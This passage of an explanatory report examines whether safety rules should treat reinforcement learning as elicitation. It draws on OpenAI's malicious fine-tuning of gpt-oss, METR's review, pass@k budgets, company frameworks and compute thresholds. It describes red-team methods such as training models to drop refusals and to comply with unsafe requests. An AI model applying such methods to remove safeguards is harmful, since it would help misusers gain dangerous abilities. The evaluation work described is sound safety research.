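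METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, describes another way the result could become outdated. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights. A malicious user could then build on those weights without paying for the retraining. The review did not cover this scenario because OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker.

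In the model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as designed to find the "upper-bound capabilities of the model", but says the results of the hacking exercises "likely represent lower bounds" because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. It is safer to treat both sets of results as lower bounds, because a training run shows that a model can do at least what it did. Treating them as upper bounds requires a further argument about why nobody else will do better.

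### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI showed METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang an early draft and unpublished details of the training. The three submitted 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

Some of the changes affected the results. METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model. METR had also asked for training material that looked more like the test, which led OpenAI to add the data on faulty protocols. It had also requested separate figures for refusals and real failures. Without these, the jump from 0% on the long written answers could have been mistaken for a gain in biological ability.

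ProtocolQA received so much attention because it was nearly the only thing keeping o3 from being classified as High. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests. One reviewer wanted to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it was the only one of the four that measured the ability to detect errors.

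METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI hadn't published which scores would lead it to rate a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share the numbers, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. It also described the decision as holistic, based on threat models and available safeguards as well as scores.

This weakens the argument from o3. If OpenAI put o3 below High purely because of its capabilities, then a tuned gpt-oss that can do less is below High too. But if o3's safeguards helped keep it below High, the comparison doesn't carry over to a model whose users can remove every safeguard. Outsiders also can't tell how far below High o3 was, so they can't judge whether better elicitation could bring a tuned gpt-oss up to High.

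OpenAI set limits on METR's review. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says this didn't change its conclusions. The review is good evidence that the experiments improved, but it was not meant as an independent assessment of the model's danger. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

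### Small steps between open models

Besides the comparison with High, OpenAI argued that publishing the weights would give attackers little that they didn't already have, because on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The evidence for this grew when Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the testing.

The argument doesn't depend much on whether RL sharpens or expands capabilities, since an attacker could apply the same training to any of these models. But it assumes that the models respond equally well to training, which nobody tested and which was not true of the chess models.

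Judging release after release by marginal risk also creates a problem. If every new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even as the releases together take open models past the level of capability that all the developers wanted to avoid. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued.

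### Closed models and results that age

OpenAI has used part of the same procedure on models whose weights it has not released. It trained versions of o3 and ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, to comply with unsafe requests. It also tried the full malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini before applying it to gpt-oss, and gave the reviewers transcripts from those tests.

The version of o3 without refusals served as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. That estimate is reasonable while attackers have to go through OpenAI's service. It would be too low if somebody stole the weights, because the thief could add the kind of domain training that gpt-oss received and o3, in these comparisons, did not. The test of gpt-oss was therefore more demanding, although o3 was the more capable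 model to begin with.

A developer can at least test a closed model again and tighten access if the new result is more worrying. This may be necessary within months, because hacking scores can rise quickly. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

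The two scores come from different models, so the 49-point rise doesn't measure how much later elicitation improved the first model, and the scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from RL. In this series of tests, the rise from 0% to above the experts' 20% on long biology answers does come from a single model, but removing refusals explains at least the start of it. Still, between August and November OpenAI found some way to make its models much better at the kind of exercise on which its tuning of gpt-oss had gained almost nothing. If part of the improvement came from training that would also work on older weights, anyone who learned the method could apply it to gpt-oss-120b, and the published worst case would be out of date.

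## Whether safety rules should treat reinforcement learning as elicitation

When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, it counted whatever an attacker could add with RL as part of the risk of publishing the weights. Safety rules could require every developer to do the same, which would treat RL as elicitation, like a better prompt or access to a web browser. Or the rules could treat RL as further development, which produces a new model with its own risks.

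If safety rules treat reinforcement learning (RL) as elicitation, tests before release have to include some of it, which makes them stricter. But a developer who runs more RL afterwards can argue that it only brought out capabilities the model already had, so the old assessment still applies. If the rules treat RL as further development, the first test can be lighter, but every substantial round of RL requires another. A developer who wanted to do as little testing as possible would therefore call RL development before release and elicitation afterwards.

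### The case for counting it

Someone who wants to misuse a model may need far less computation for further training than pretraining took. If a graphics processor does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a pretraining run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $69 million. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a million dollars, could add about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 1.4% as many, though probably fewer because RL tends to use processors less efficiently. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights doesn't have to pay for the pretraining.

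A small amount of RL can also add substantial ability. In the experiments with invented puzzles, 100 updates made the model reliably solve more than a fifth of the problems it previously couldn't. Whether those abilities were latent makes no difference to someone who wants to misuse the model. If a week of training could give a model a dangerous ability, and its weights can't be recalled once released, it makes sense to decide on release as if the model already had that ability.

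A rule that ignored RL would also be easy to evade. A developer could stop training just short of a dangerous level of capability, pass the test, publish the weights and let users do the remaining training. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI restates its earlier position that tests of open models should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

With a closed model, the developer is the party most likely to run more RL. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that it can release better models more often because advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". If a test leaves out training the developer plans to do next month, the result will soon be out of date.

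### The case against

With enough training, a large network can learn almost anything. The small model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 gained abilities by training on R1's answers, and it would be odd to say that all of R1's skill was already latent in it. Nearly every model would fail a test that allows unlimited training, and a test that allows a lot of training partly measures the tester's data. If two laboratories test the same weights, and one has 10,000 expert solutions while the other has none, the first will probably report a more dangerous model. A strict rule would therefore give developers an incentive to hire testers with poor data.

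The tests also cost money and take time. A million-dollar run in each of two domains, for ten releases a year, comes to $20 million a year, which a large company can afford but a university can't. The developer also has to find specialists in the weeks before a release, and the tests leave it with weights tuned for harm, which it must guard or destroy.

OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, plus occasional deeper tests. It calls for fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to publish the weights. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, saying the framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he welcomed the update overall. OpenAI's narrower approach is reasonable for a closed model, as long as nobody steals the weights and the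 developer doesn't sell fine-tuning as a service.

People may also think that passing a safety test proves more than it does. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss stayed below its High threshold "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". That result covers only OpenAI's own runs, but a customer or legislator, especially one who believes that RL only sharpens existing abilities, could easily conclude that no amount of training would make the model dangerous.

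### Reporting capability by budget

Most of these objections apply to training without a stated limit. An evaluator can instead report the model's scores after different amounts of training and with different amounts of inference compute. Rule-makers can then specify which people they are worried about, estimate how much training and inference compute those people could afford, and compare the model's score at that level with a threshold.

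An evaluator can apply a rule that specifies a training budget without deciding whether reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing capabilities or expands them. The evaluator uses the score at that budget, whether scores level off or keep climbing as the budget grows. The dispute matters only when someone extrapolates to a larger budget than the evaluator tested.

The right training budget for a safety test depends on who can access the model. Someone who uses a closed model through a website cannot train it, but may be able to make thousands of attempts before the developer notices. If the weights are published, the budget should match what the best-funded plausible misuser could spend over all the years the weights will circulate. A government that stole the weights might outspend the evaluator, in which case no affordable test is enough and the developer has to rely on security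 or assume the worst. If the concern is what a model might do inside the company training it, the budget should match what the developer will spend on its next RL run.

The report should state the training data and method as well as the dollar amount, because $1,000 spent on worked solutions can improve a model much more than $1,000 spent on blind search. It should also state that the result covers only training up to the tested budget. Anyone who trains beyond that budget needs to run a new test. A model whose weights have been public for a few years also needs a new test, because training gets cheaper over time.

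### An example with three budgets

A newspaper prints a weekly cipher with a cash prize. Its editors decide that an AI model is a problem if it gives an entrant at least a 50% chance of solving the cipher. They consider three kinds of entrant. A casual reader does no training and asks the model once. An enthusiast spends $1,000 on RL with old puzzles and can make up to 100 attempts at the new one. A syndicate spends $100,000 on RL and can make up to 1,000 attempts.

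The newspaper's evaluators train copies of the model at each budget. On a single attempt, the untrained model solves the cipher 0.1% of the time. This rises to 0.5% after $1,000 of training and 5% after $100,000. If attempts are independent, the pass@k formula gives the other columns:

| Training | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
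| $100,000 | 5% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Entrants can tell when they have solved a cipher because the right answer reads as ordinary English, so they can make as many attempts as they can afford and send in the one that works. The casual reader therefore has a 0.1% chance of success, the enthusiast has a 39% chance, and the syndicate is almost certain to succeed. The model would pass under a rule aimed at enthusiasts but fail under one aimed at syndicates. On an ordinary benchmark with one attempt per puzzle, it would have scored 5% at most, even after the expensive training.

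The enthusiast has a 39% chance with 100 attempts and would need only 139 to reach the threshold of an even chance. If computation becomes effectively four times cheaper each year, as the estimate discussed with Ord's forecasts implies, the price of 100 attempts will buy 139 in about three months. In a year it will buy 400, which gives an 87% chance even without more training. Editors who wanted the assessment to last a year would have to test at roughly four times the enthusiast's present budget.

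Now suppose the puzzle gives the location of a buried box, and the model has the same chances of naming the right spot. To check an answer, the syndicate has to drive out and dig. If it has time for only five holes, its chance of finding the box is 23% (1 − 0.95^5), and generating a thousand candidate sites wouldn't improve that. It would have to train the model to a success rate of about 13% per attempt to have an even chance.

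The two puzzles need different tests, although the model is equally good at both. With the cipher, repeated attempts can replace training altogether, since even the untrained model has a 63% chance of solving it in 1,000 attempts. With the buried box, the syndicate gets most of its advantage from training. An evaluator who reported only pass@1 would underestimate the danger for the cipher, and one who reported only pass@1,000 would greatly overestimate it for the box.

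Checking can also get easier. If a second model could rank the thousand sites and put the right one in its top five half the time, the syndicate's chance of success would be back at about 50%. Evaluators should look for such shortcuts before they decide a task is hard to check.

By the usual definition, RL has only sharpened this model, because the model would probably have solved the cipher within 1,000 attempts without it. If the model's chance of success before RL had been one in a million, reaching the same final 5% would have counted as expansion. The bottom row of the table and the verdict on the syndicate would be the same in both cases.

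### What existing frameworks ask for

Developers and regulators already use parts of this approach. The table compares four texts from 2025: three companies' safety frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Text | Elicitation | Whose resources to match | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
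| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A model that hardly refuses, the best available tools, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model | A new frontier model, a major change in access, or an update with unexpectedly large gains |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | A model without safety training, with allowance for tools, expert prompting and fine-tuning | A realistic attacker | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning |
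| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | Tools and other additions to the model | Whoever is likely to build systems on the model | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning and more inference compute | Misusers relevant to the risk in question | Trigger points that the developer sets, and material changes such as further post-training |

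Companies revise these texts often. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a rewritten version 3 in February 2026, but the older wording is still useful because it deals directly with fine-tuning. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

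None of the four texts specifies the size of the elicitation budget. Two developers could both claim to match a realistic attacker, one with a $10,000 run and the other with a $1 million run, and in the example above that difference would determine the result. The EU Code comes closest to the budget approach because it mentions both fine-tuning and inference compute and ties them to particular misusers. But it leaves the developer to estimate how much those misusers could spend.

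Anthropic's older policy listed fine-tuning among its "capability elicitation methods" but still required a full new assessment after six months' worth of such improvements. Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. Calendar time is a crude unit when spending on RL is growing quickly, since six months of RL in 2026 may involve far more training than six months in 2024.

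Rules that require new tests at set multiples of compute can miss important improvements. OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first version, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase, and also after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If the move from o1 to o3 took only about 9% more training compute, as in Ord's illustration, a rule based on doubling could easily have missed it. Yet OpenAI's current framework gives that move as its example of a "generational model improvement".

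OpenAI also has to test models during training, because its two thresholds require safeguards at different stages. A model that reaches High needs them before release, whereas one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. More RL can push an unreleased model over the Critical threshold. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. These reviews control who can use the model, but on their own they don't limit how much RL it receives within a stage.

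AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's commitment to regard any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, which guards against reading too much into a passed safety test. OpenAI repeats this commitment in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. It also says there that it builds in safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

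The same document commits OpenAI to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. That record would be a good place to state a training budget. For example, OpenAI could say that its conclusion about a model with public weights holds for misusers who spend up to $1 million on RL, and name the methods it tried.

California may go further. A group of experts convened by the governor has recommended independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, if the legislature approves the proposal, licensed outside organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess models continuously. Continuous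 testing would largely settle when to test again, but the testers would still have to choose how much training and how many attempts to allow in each test.

### Compute thresholds and whether RL counts

These duties apply only to the models a law covers, and legislators have mostly defined coverage by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

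California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. 机器之心 notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same computation threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, the computation needed to reach the European threshold costs about $14 million, and the American one about $139 million.

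Computation used for RL counts toward a model's training total under both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A recital in the AI Act includes computation for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, and lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The recital doesn't name RL, but RL plainly fits its description.

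RL compute can therefore bring a model under SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Suppose that pretraining took 6 × 10^25 operations. If RL adds a tenth as much, the total is 6.6 × 10^25 and the definition doesn't apply. If RL adds as much as pretraining, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the definition applies. Whether the law counted RL hardly mattered when RL was a tiny share of training, but now it can determine whether a model is covered.

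How to count the computing power used for RL is less obvious, because it goes into both generating answers and training on them. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one. In the expert-iteration experiments on locked models, each round generated 640 answers and trained on the best 64. If the answers were equally long, generating them took about 77% of the operations, so a developer who counted only the training updates would report less than a quarter of the total. SB 53 refers to the computing power used for RL, which most naturally includes both generation and training.

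Distillation is a harder case because a small model trained on the answers of a heavily trained teacher gets some of the benefit of the teacher's RL without repeating it. The AI Act's mention of synthetic data covers the compute used to produce those answers, but not obviously the compute used to train the teacher.

Compute thresholds also don't cover a misuser's own training. The million-dollar attacker's 7 × 10^23 operations are about 7% of the European threshold and 0.7% of the Californian one. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. This reasonably avoids burdening thousands of small firms, but it means that the original developer has to anticipate in its testing what others might add.

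### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, but not which ones exceeded that threshold. 机器之心 attributes the statement to a post by McCandlish, who added that many of the models took far fewer, while IT之家 attributes it to Kaplan. Neither outlet gives a figure for any particular model.

Anthropic also may not count computation the way the laws do. In 机器之心's account, McCandlish was talking about the computation used in a single training run, and Kaplan said that developers still need enormous amounts of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If the figure for a single run leaves out some of the RL, the total under SB 53 would be higher, and if it leaves out synthetic data, the total under the AI Act would be higher too.

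If the statement is accurate, some of the most capable models of 2026 weren't frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the compute threshold, and would still need to publish a safety framework. But the law requires a report only with each new frontier model, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish one for models below the threshold. A developer can still apply its own standards to those models, and OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its framework for legal compliance, doesn't depend on compute thresholds.

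According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, and Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25. That would bring more of today's strongest models under the law, but it would cover fewer strong models as algorithms improved. If better algorithms roughly triple effective computation each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^25 in about two years.
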